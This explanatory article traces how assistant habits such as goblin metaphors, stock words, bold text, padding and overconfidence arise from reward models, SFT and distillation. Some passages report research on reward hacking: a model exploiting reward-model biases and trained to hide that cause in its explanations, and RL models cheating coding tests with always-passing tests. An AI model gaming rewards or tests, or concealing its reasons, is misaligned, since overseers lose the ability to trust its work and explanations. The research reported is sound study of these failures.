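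Even in training, the parallel rise doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward caused both increases, since some other part of the same run could have raised mentions with and without the prompt. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblin mentions still spread. OpenAI reports no such experiment and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

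### The loop between model generations

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. RL rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the word "goblin", so the model uses the word more often in its rollouts. OpenAI then uses some of these rollouts as examples for SFT, and the model trained on them produces the word even more readily. If the examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns the word as part of its ordinary style.

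An invented example shows how such a loop could go unnoticed. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of answers, and each new generation of the model triples its odds of appearing. The word would appear in 0.3% of answers after one generation, 2.6% after three and 42% after six. A developer who looked only at the first generation would see that the rate had tripled, but hardly any users would have encountered the word. OpenAI was in a similar position after GPT-5.1.

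Reusing rollouts would not cause the tripling by itself, because a model that copied its examples perfectly would use the word exactly as often as they do. The rate rises again only if a reward favours the word or developers select rollouts that contain it more often than average. Reuse matters because the next model starts from the rate the last one reached, instead of from the word's much lower frequency in ordinary text.

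The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence about the reward. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found "many datapoints" containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It doesn't report their number or share, or how many came from earlier models. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from these examples, but the search doesn't show how much of the habit came from them.

### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

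OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and it filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after the Nerdy personality was retired, but this is weak evidence that the model itself changed. Nerdy had produced two-thirds of all mentions. If its users moved to other personalities and saw goblins at the usual rate there, the total would fall by about two-thirds without any retraining.

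GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, which is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained on the faulty reward, so the habit could have come from old data, the old reward or both.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) gives the text, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the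 ban, for people who want the model to mention the creatures.

Besides the ban, OpenAI also changed the rewards and the data. PC Gamer overlooks those changes when it calls the ban a "band aid solution" and concludes that OpenAI hasn't addressed the root cause, though its criticism is fair for GPT-5.5 in Codex. It's unclear from the April report whether the changes work, because it has no figures for a model that OpenAI trained with them from the start.

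### Small checks from outside

Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports the claim that the habit existed, though it doesn't show what caused it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Arena plotted GPT models' use of creature words in its own traffic and confirmed the habit. Its version of GPT-5.5 had no instruction against mentioning creatures.

The same post describes about an hour of experiments with five models, using ten answers per model for each prompt. The table shows how many of the ten answers included a goblin when there was no system prompt.

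| Model | "Creature that starts with G" | Favourite word starting with g and ending with n | What to discuss about fantasy and adventure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Codex prompt, which includes the ban, goblins appeared in only four of 150 answers. When GPT-5.5 was given the creature question five times in the ChatGPT app, it answered gorilla three times, giraffe once and gecko once. When asked in another test whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the Codex prompt and "good" all ten times with it.

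These results are not good evidence against the idea that preference training caused the habit. The post argues that they are, because such training should make goblins turn up in these tests. But OpenAI described goblins as metaphors in longer answers, and most of these tests asked for a single word. A sample of ten is also too small to detect a modest habit. If a word appears in 2.6% of answers, there is a 77% chance that none of ten answers will contain it.

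GPT-5.2 named a goblin eight times out of ten when asked for a word, which is unlikely to be chance. But in ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.2 did. Naming a goblin when asked for a word seems to be a different behaviour from calling an oven a goblin.

### A goblin habit made in the laboratory

Researchers can't retrain ChatGPT, but they can give a small open model a similar habit and measure where it spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, had a language model answer ordinary requests while always using the word "goblin". They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the answers, with the same system prompt in front of every example. They did this for every combination of the two models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours (using "goblin", sycophancy, cheating on coding tests and shorter reasoning), which produced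 120 trained models.

For each model, they measured how closely the behaviour stayed tied to its training prompt:

$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average } B(\text{other prompts})$$

For goblins, *B* is the percentage of answers that contain the word. A Δ near zero means the habit has spread everywhere, provided the model learned it.

After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under other prompts. After training with a prompt for a playful mentor, the gap between the training prompt and other prompts was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt. This fits poorly with the simplest version of OpenAI's account, because the Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor.

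Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, the way it behaves without a system prompt, influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes this persona should therefore spread widely, while training under a very different persona should have little effect outside that persona. To measure how different two prompts are, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and compared the results. The farther a training prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

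Another experiment comes closer to what may have happened at OpenAI. The researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then did so again under a different prompt. On average over three such prompts, the gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. The second round raised the rate about equally under all prompts, so the goblins already present after the first round can only partly explain the smaller gap. Earlier goblin training also made sycophancy spread more widely, reducing its gap from 20.7 points to 7.4.

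If ChatGPT worked the same way, goblins in the general SFT data would have taught the model the word directly and made the effects of later Nerdy training more likely to spread. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the order of its training for anyone to check this.

The idea of a default persona explains the goblins less well than it explains the other behaviours. When the researchers trained a model to answer web texts under the playful prompt the same way it would by default, the later gap for sycophancy fell from 26.0 points to 5.6, and the gap for cheating disappeared. The gap for goblins fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3.

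SFT also differs from what OpenAI did, because every example demonstrated the word. Zhao and colleagues used RL in a separate coding experiment, where the model could earn full marks by writing a test that always passes. They trained Qwen3-4B under a programmer prompt, and it cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under one that explicitly prohibited cheating. RL can evidently spread a rewarded behaviour well beyond the training prompt.

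The researchers also tested a way to contain it. While training under one prompt, they penalised any change in the model's behaviour under the default prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \text{default}, x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \text{default}, x)\big)\Big]$$

A KL penalty can be applied only under prompts where the developer wants the model's behavior to stay the same. When Llama and Qwen were trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", this penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama and from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen. The habit remained just as strong under the training prompt. For a feature like Nerdy, the penalty would therefore reduce goblin mentions for users of other personalities, but not for users of Nerdy itself.

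In the coding experiment, a similar penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested. Accuracy under the programmer prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% after ordinary RL and 38.0% before training. Results varied by several points between runs, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement remained.

### Spread to biases that training never rewarded

In the goblin case, one habit spread to new contexts, but in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, a model picked up *new* habits because it had learned that reward models score them highly. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 biases for reward models. These fictional biases included giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and low scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

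The researchers first trained the model on artificial documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and food blogs, that presented the biases as real discoveries. They then used SFT and RL to train it to exploit 47 of them. They held out the other five and removed SFT examples where any of those could apply. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself.

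The documents alone hardly changed the model's behaviour. After training rewarded the model for exploiting the 47 biases, it did so more often, and it also began to exploit the five that training had never rewarded. When the prompt included a news article about a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks, the model sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer to an unrelated question. It did this more often when the article was about reward models than when the article described the same kind of bias in other groups, such as mathematicians.

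Models that weren't trained on the documents showed much less of this behaviour, so its spread depended on what the model had learned about reward models as well as on the rewards themselves. The spread of the goblin habit can be explained more simply. Goblins, raccoons and pigeons are similar enough as metaphors that using one can lead to using another, whereas adding chocolate to recipes and writing poems that refer to themselves have little in common except that a fictional study listed them together.

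Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the same documents and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They replaced the SFT and RL stages with DPO, using pairs in which one answer exploited more of the biases than the other. In tests with 100 prompts per bias, the model again exploited the held-out biases more often after training. It didn't generalise to those biases when they used only SFT on the high-scoring answers. Copying rewarded answers can clearly pass on habits that appear in them, but here the model developed habits absent from the training answers only when it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.

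The replication also found an internal feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activations, that may help explain how the model connects the biases. The feature was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and also when it processed the documents about reward models. But it also responds to ordinary technical text, so it isn't a reliable sign of reward-seeking.

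Both groups also trained their models to hide what they were doing. Before this training, the Llama model's explanations of its odd habits readily cited reward model biases. Afterwards, they described the same habits as helpful and almost never mentioned reward models. An assistant's explanation of a habit is therefore weak evidence of its cause, since training can change the explanation without changing the habit.

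Marks and colleagues gave the Claude model to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained, to see whether they could find the cause anyway. The three teams with access to its training data all found the documents about reward models, the fastest after 90 minutes. The fourth team could only talk to the model. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours without finding the cause, and identified fewer than 15% of the biases. People outside OpenAI who wondered about the goblins were in much the same position as the fourth team.

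## Which other habits come from the reward model, and how can one tell?

OpenAI could search its own rollouts and rewards for the cause of the goblins. Outside researchers usually have only an assistant's answers and some open models for comparison, so they have to consider other causes before they attribute a habit to the reward.

### Other possible causes

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) lists several explanations for ChatGPT's overuse of certain words in scientific writing that could apply to almost any habit.

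A model may simply use a word as often as it appears in the model's pretraining text. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's pretraining text, so Juzek and Ward looked at scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia instead. ChatGPT used the words they studied far more often than those sources did. They also found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, but most of their samples had only about a million words, so a word with a rate of one per million would appear about once in each.

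The habit may also come from the example answers in SFT. This explanation is the hardest to separate from preference training, because few developers release the model as it was between the two stages.

A system prompt or a request for academic style can also bring out words that the model rarely uses elsewhere. Anyone can check this by changing the prompt.

Sampling settings can exaggerate a habit. A language model chooses each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likely ones. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). If a model would write "delve" 60% of the time and "look" 40%, a temperature of 0.5 raises "delve" to 69%. But if "delve" starts at 10% and "look" at 90%, the same setting lowers "delve" to about 1%. A low temperature strengthens a preference the model already has, but can't turn a rare word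 into a common one.

A habit may have more than one cause. For instance, SFT examples could introduce a phrase, and a reward could then make it more common.

### Four tests

Researchers can test for these causes in four main ways. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) used three of them on the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", a construction that English readers also associate with chatbots.

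The weakest test compares an assistant's answers with human text. In 5,285 answers from five commercial models, Peng and colleagues found the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often per character as in human writing. Such a comparison can show that a habit exists, but not where it came from. The result also depends on the human text, which here answered different prompts and contained only 38 examples of the construction. Not every use is a fault, either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 307 of the models' uses in context and classed 52.8% as correct but unnecessary. It classed a third of the human uses the same way.

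A stronger test compares checkpoints from before and after preference training, which can show the stage at which a habit grows. Peng and colleagues examined 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The construction became more common between the base model and SFT in all five families, so preference training can't be the only cause. It became more common again after DPO in the two families that had a DPO checkpoint. Comparing only the base and released models would not have separated the two stages.

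Most of the open models don't have the habit that the researchers wanted to explain, so they may also be a poor guide to commercial ones. The highest rate at any open checkpoint was 1.41 uses per 10,000 characters, and ten of the twelve checkpoints were below 0.5. The human rate was 0.94, and the commercial models ranged from 2.4 to 8.7.

Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in one feature can also show whether a reward model favours that feature. Peng and colleagues changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" and left the rest of each answer alone. Where the construction was unnecessary, three of five reward models preferred "not X, but Y" in 68% to 77% of the pairs that didn't tie. They still preferred it when another model had rated the two versions equally good. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred "Y, not X".

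This test can't show that a policy would learn the preference, since training reinforces only what the policy samples. Researchers can also rarely test the reward model that trained the assistant.

The strongest test is to retrain the model with a different reward and keep everything else the same. If the habit changes by more than it would between two ordinary runs, the reward is responsible. Peng and colleagues propose such an experiment but did not run it. They would edit only the preference pairs that contain the construction, hold the starting model, prompts and number of updates constant, and repeat the training with several random seeds. The repeats matter because Zhong's 60 runs showed how much training can vary by chance.

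Even a clean retraining result applies only to the model in the experiment. To show that a released assistant's habit came from its reward, the developer would have to retrain that assistant. OpenAI reports no such experiment for either the flattery or the goblins.

### Length

Some of the best evidence that a habit comes from the reward model is for length, though most of it is old. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward that a policy gains in RL comes from writing longer answers. They started with SFT versions of Llama 7B and used three preference datasets: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack) and artificial dialogues (RLCD). RL lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

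The researchers then sorted the answers into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the rewards within each group before and after RL. The gain that doesn't depend on length is

$$G = \sum_b w_b\,\big[\bar r_{\mathrm{RL}}(b) - \bar r_{\mathrm{SFT}}(b)\big]$$

where *b* is a length group, *w_b* is its share of all the answers and the bars denote averages. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

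| Dataset | Share of reward gain not due to length | Same, with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 27.2% | 19.1% |

In ordinary training on WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before RL were as long as those from after it, so there was little to compare. The last column is more reliable for these two datasets because the stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together. Stack's answers couldn't grow much because they were already near the maximum length.

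These figures don't show that the extra length was useless, because longer answers can contain more information. Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward model with a score that ignored everything except length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here *L* is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. AI judges preferred the resulting models to the SFT models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

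Training on length alone must have changed something besides length that the judges liked, so its results don't show that the learned rewards taught the models only length. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long as the normally trained model's. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave a higher average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

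Adding a length penalty to the reward shortened answers on the RLCD dataset from an average of 94 tokens to 72. That was still above the 59 tokens before RL, and judges preferred these answers to those from normal RL only 44% of the time. Training with the penalty failed altogether on the other two datasets.

An experiment with the WebGPT data showed the source of the preference most clearly. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which shows that the model had learned very little from those choices apart from length.

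Current assistants may be wordy for reasons other than their reward models. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise padding, and Rufus-Air's answers had grown longer before its developers started using a learned reward model.

### Stock words

Nobody has yet published a retraining experiment for words such as "delve". Juzek and Ward began by searching 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024. They went through the largest increases by hand, excluding words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50. They then had GPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. It overused 21 of the 50 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Almost all of the 21 were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed, so the assistant seems to have accelerated a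 trend.

To look for a cause, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and released assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The assistant used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model, and "nuanced" 84 times as often. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the base model used "nuanced" only once or twice, a rate of 0.6 per million. The assistant also used "radar" 27 times as often, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar and it stayed on topic better.

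The two versions differ in SFT as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the more plausible cause because nobody had shown that SFT leads to overused words. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but it's weaker now that Peng and colleagues have found a verbal habit growing during SFT in five model families.

Juzek and Ward also asked whether people prefer text with these words. Their first attempt, in 2024, was inconclusive because participants' slight preference for abstracts without the words could have been due to chance. Participants clearly disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. The researchers had also forced GPT-3.5 to include at least three of the words, which probably made some abstracts awkward.

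The 2025 experiment was better designed. The researchers had Llama write hundreds of versions of each abstract and removed any that contained one of the 21 notorious words. For each of 30 abstracts, they paired a version that had many of the other words the assistant overuses with a version of similar length that had few. To match the workers who label preference data, they recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, then excluded 46.8% of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

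Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant contributed up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but they tested the preference against 0% instead of 50%, the relevant comparison. By the model's standard error, the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

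Even if the preference is real, it looks too small to explain a 29-fold increase in a word's use. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference is a bonus of about 0.1, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a word by 2.6. A 29-fold increase would need a preference of about 58% for that word alone, whereas the participants were comparing texts that differed in many words. When the version with more favoured words included "nuanced", the word that had increased most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. A smaller β or a later stage of training could have amplified a weak preference, but so could SFT.

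The habit isn't limited to English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes Juzek's comparison of GPT-4.1's writing with human text in 34 languages. The model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasise" in 24 of them. A single reward could cause this across languages, but so could mostly English SFT examples. The Korean study also says that Juzek and Ward found preference training to be the most likely origin of such words. Their own conclusions are more cautious, and in 2024 they called their evidence mixed.

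### Bold text, lists and emojis

The evidence is better for formatting, because researchers have changed the reward and retrained the policy. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first removed a type of formatting from answers and asked various graders to choose between the two versions. The table shows how often each grader chose the formatted version in 200 pairs per type of formatting, with ties counted as half.

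| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta (a DPO model) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Most of the graders preferred bold text, but they disagreed about emojis. A developer who relied on GPT-4's judgements would have rewarded emojis, while one who used FsfairX would have discouraged them. In public preference data, people also preferred bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they didn't share its preference for emojis.

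A reward model can learn a formatting preference from very little data. One trained on 71,600 pairs of answers without bold text chose bold versions 57.5% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the bold answer won raised this to 88%. A similar number of pairs with lists raised the model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

They then used four of these reward models to label answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, and trained the model on the labels with DPO. The starting model, prompts and method were the same each time. Every trained model used more bold text and lists than the starting model. Those trained with the reward models that most strongly favoured a format used that format more. This is direct evidence that a preference in the reward model can spread to the policy.

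The effect was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score. After one round with 20,000 prompts, an iterative form of DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and the formatting kept increasing. RL also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO and RL can reinforce formatting that the policy has only just started to use, whereas ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of answers.

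The main rival explanation is that the formatting predates the experiment. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used a lot of bold text and lists, which it could have learned from SFT examples or from Meta's own preference training. For the iterative and RL runs, Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama that had only gone through SFT and used much less formatting. Preference training can evidently add a lot of formatting beyond what a model learns from SFT. Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain any model with a reward for emojis, so the cause of the emoji habit is still unresolved.

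### Unearned confidence

A confident assistant isn't necessarily overconfident. What matters is *calibration*, the match between how sure a model claims to be and how often it is right. Researchers commonly sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\big|$$

where *n_b* of the *n* answers fall into group *b*. If a model claims 90% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time, this calibration error is 30 percentage points.

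In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Two models trained only with SFT gave a range of ratings, while their counterparts trained with RL or DPO mostly gave ratings near the top. The researchers then attached high or low confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers. Reward models scored the versions with high ratings above those with low ratings, whether the answer was good or bad.

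To test whether this preference affects a policy, they fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. They then ran RL with the ordinary and the corrected reward models on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence rating. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Dataset | Wrong answers, ordinary reward model | Calibration error, ordinary reward model | Calibration error, corrected reward model |
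|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5% | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| Science (SciQ) | 9.6% | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 22.5% | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 55.9% | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Counting objects | 49.7% | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 49.9% | 49.5 | 38.5 |

With the ordinary reward model, the calibration error is almost exactly the share of wrong answers, as it would be if every answer were stated with complete confidence. The corrected reward model reduced the error on all six datasets, so the reward influences a model's stated confidence.

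It's less clear that ordinary RL creates the problem. Leng and colleagues write that RL makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When the RL prompts didn't ask for confidence ratings, Llama's calibration error when answering without reasoning was lower after RL than before on four of the six datasets, partly because the model had become more accurate. The SFT model was already badly overconfident. It got 12% of the school mathematics questions right with a calibration error of 86 percentage points, so its average stated confidence must have been close to 98%.

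The corrected reward model reduced Mistral 7B's calibration error on mathematics, science and common sense questions, but the model's confidence ratings became slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model can produce this result by claiming less confidence in every answer, so the training may also have lowered Mistral 7B's confidence overall without much improving its ability to tell which answers were right.

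Numerical ratings are rare in conversation, but Fein and colleagues found a similar preference with an ordinary hedge, so the bias isn't just a reaction to an unfamiliar format.

### Persuasive mistakes

An assistant can also become better at convincing people of wrong answers. To detect this, researchers have to measure how often people accept wrong answers before and after training, since overall acceptance might rise only because the answers have improved. Wang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024) as finding that RLHF can make answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

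They speculate that a reward model's preference for invented details may be one cause, but didn't train a policy to check this.

Another possible cause is the raters' own mistakes, like those in Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions. To separate the two explanations, one could train some policies on labels from ordinary raters and others on labels from raters with more time and access to sources. One could then compare how often other people accept each group's wrong answers.

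### The evidence for each habit

| Habit | Best evidence | Strongest rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Retraining with a length penalty (Singhal and colleagues) | Other reward signals, since several newer reward models penalise padding | Well supported for models of 2023, uncertain for current ones |
| Stock words | Base and released models compared, plus a small rater preference (Juzek and Ward) | SFT examples | Plausible but not shown |
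| "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin | Matched answers scored by five reward models (Peng and colleagues) | SFT, which also made it more common | Plausible, and ready for a retraining test |
| Bold text and lists | Retraining with four reward models (Zhang and colleagues) | Formatting already present in the starting model | Well supported as amplification by the reward |
| Emojis | Matched answers, on which graders disagree (Zhang and colleagues) | SFT examples or system prompts | Open |
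| Unearned confidence | Retraining with a corrected reward model (Leng and colleagues) | Overconfidence already present after SFT | Reward affects it but is not the only source |
| Persuasive mistakes | A reward model's preference for invented details (Wang and colleagues) | Greater fluency from pretraining and SFT | Unsettled |

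## How do an assistant's habits reach models that people run themselves?

A local model can flatter its user or pad its answers even if its developer never trained it against a reward model. The habit may have come from another assistant, through copied weights, example answers, token probabilities or preference labels. What the local model picks up depends on which of these its developer used.

### Copied weights

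The most direct route is a compressed copy. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that it fits on smaller hardware. The 4-bit release of Qwen3-32B, for example, needs about 16 gigabytes instead of 64. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used this release to write training documents. Rounding shifts the model's probabilities a little but doesn't target any particular habit, so the copy should keep nearly all of the original's habits.

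Developers also train released models further. Lambert mentions that Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2.5 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A model made this way starts with all of the original's habits and loses only those that the new training changes. Some tendencies are hard to change. Yao and colleagues followed models from base to release and found that they almost always kept trusting the same sources over others.

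People who tune a model at home often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix to add to each large one, which takes much less memory than training all the weights.

### Training on an assistant's answers

A developer without access to an assistant's weights can still collect its answers and use them for SFT. Stanford's Alpaca, an early example from 2023, used an OpenAI model's answers to 52,000 prompts, about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for teaching models to reason, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. That is roughly 8,000 tokens per prompt, compared with fewer than 200 in Alpaca.

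SFT on a teacher's text pushes the student towards the teacher's own frequencies. If *q* is the teacher's distribution over answers and *p* is the student's, the average loss is

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term depends only on the teacher, so the student can reduce the loss only by making *p* more like *q*. If the teacher opens 60% of its answers with praise, a student that matched it perfectly would do the same.

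The way a developer collects the answers can exaggerate the habit. Lambert describes an older form of distillation that approximates the teacher by its most likely answer to each prompt. If that answer always opens with praise, so does every training example, and the student learns to open with praise every time. Filtering for the "best" answers has a similar effect if the filter favors answers that contain praise.

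Companies can also limit what their assistants pass on. Lambert notes that closed services stopped returning their models' full reasoning, so developers who want reasoning examples now more often use open models as teachers. A student model may therefore learn its style of answering from one assistant and its style of reasoning from another.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A sampled answer contains only the words the teacher model produced, but distillation in the older, technical sense also trains the student on the probabilities of the other words it could have produced. If the teacher would write "delve" 20% of the time at some point in a sentence, most sampled answers won't contain it there, but the student still learns the 20%. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models, including the 2-billion-parameter one that fits on a laptop, on a larger model's probabilities.

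In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the rollouts and the teacher scores every token. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained this way. In a common version, the reward for writing token *a* after the text so far, *s*, is

$$A = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)$$

The teacher here acts as a reward model, and its own writing habits set the standard. If the student writes "delve" 1% of the time where the teacher would write it 20% of the time, the reward for the word is log 20, or about 3. If the student already writes it 40% of the time, the reward is −0.7. The reward falls to zero once the two probabilities match, whereas a reward model with a fixed preference for "delve" would keep rewarding it. A student too small to match the teacher everywhere may still exaggerate the teacher's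 habits, because this kind of training favours concentrating on the teacher's most common choices.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a preference can pass this way when the student writes all the text. They trained teachers on documents that presented an animal, such as the bear, as the one people love most. Students then continued ordinary texts, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. The students still became more likely to name it as a favourite.

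The transfer happened partly because the teacher had raised the probability of bear-related words in places where the text didn't contain them, and the student copied those probabilities. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and left 43 animal-name tokens out of the calculation, most of the transfer disappeared. Some remained when teacher and student came from the same model, perhaps because of related words the researchers had not removed.

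Both methods need the teacher's probabilities, which closed assistants generally don't provide in full. They also normally need the teacher and student to share a tokenizer (the scheme that divides text into tokens). Lambert gives this as one reason why on-policy distillation works well within a single company's model family. Outsiders who want to copy ChatGPT or Claude mostly have to train on the text those assistants produce.

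### Learning an assistant's tastes

An assistant can also influence a model without writing any of its training answers. For UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, GPT-4 rated answers by a variety of other models, and developers used the ratings as preference data. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling by a language model as standard practice for training reward models. A model trained on such ratings learns what the judge rates highly, which may differ from how the judge writes.

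Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model can exaggerate the preferences of the model that judged its training data. They had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the choices. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, then measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one. The correct answer has more detail and formatting in the benchmark's easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in its hard pairs.

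| Grader | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 70.9% | 48.2% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
| Reward model trained with RM-Distiller | 86.4% | 64.8% | 32.2% |

The ordinary reward model preferred the elaborate wrong answer about 86% of the time, far more often than GPT-4o did. Labels from Qwen3-14B produced the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to GPT-4o. The training pairs came from models of different sizes and families, and the better answers were probably often the more elaborate ones. A small reward model could learn that style more easily than the judge's other reasons for preferring an answer. RM-Distiller has the judge make minimal corrections to a rejected answer, so the two answers in a pair differ less in style. It also trains the reward model on how strongly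 the judge prefers one answer. This reduced the preference for elaborate wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

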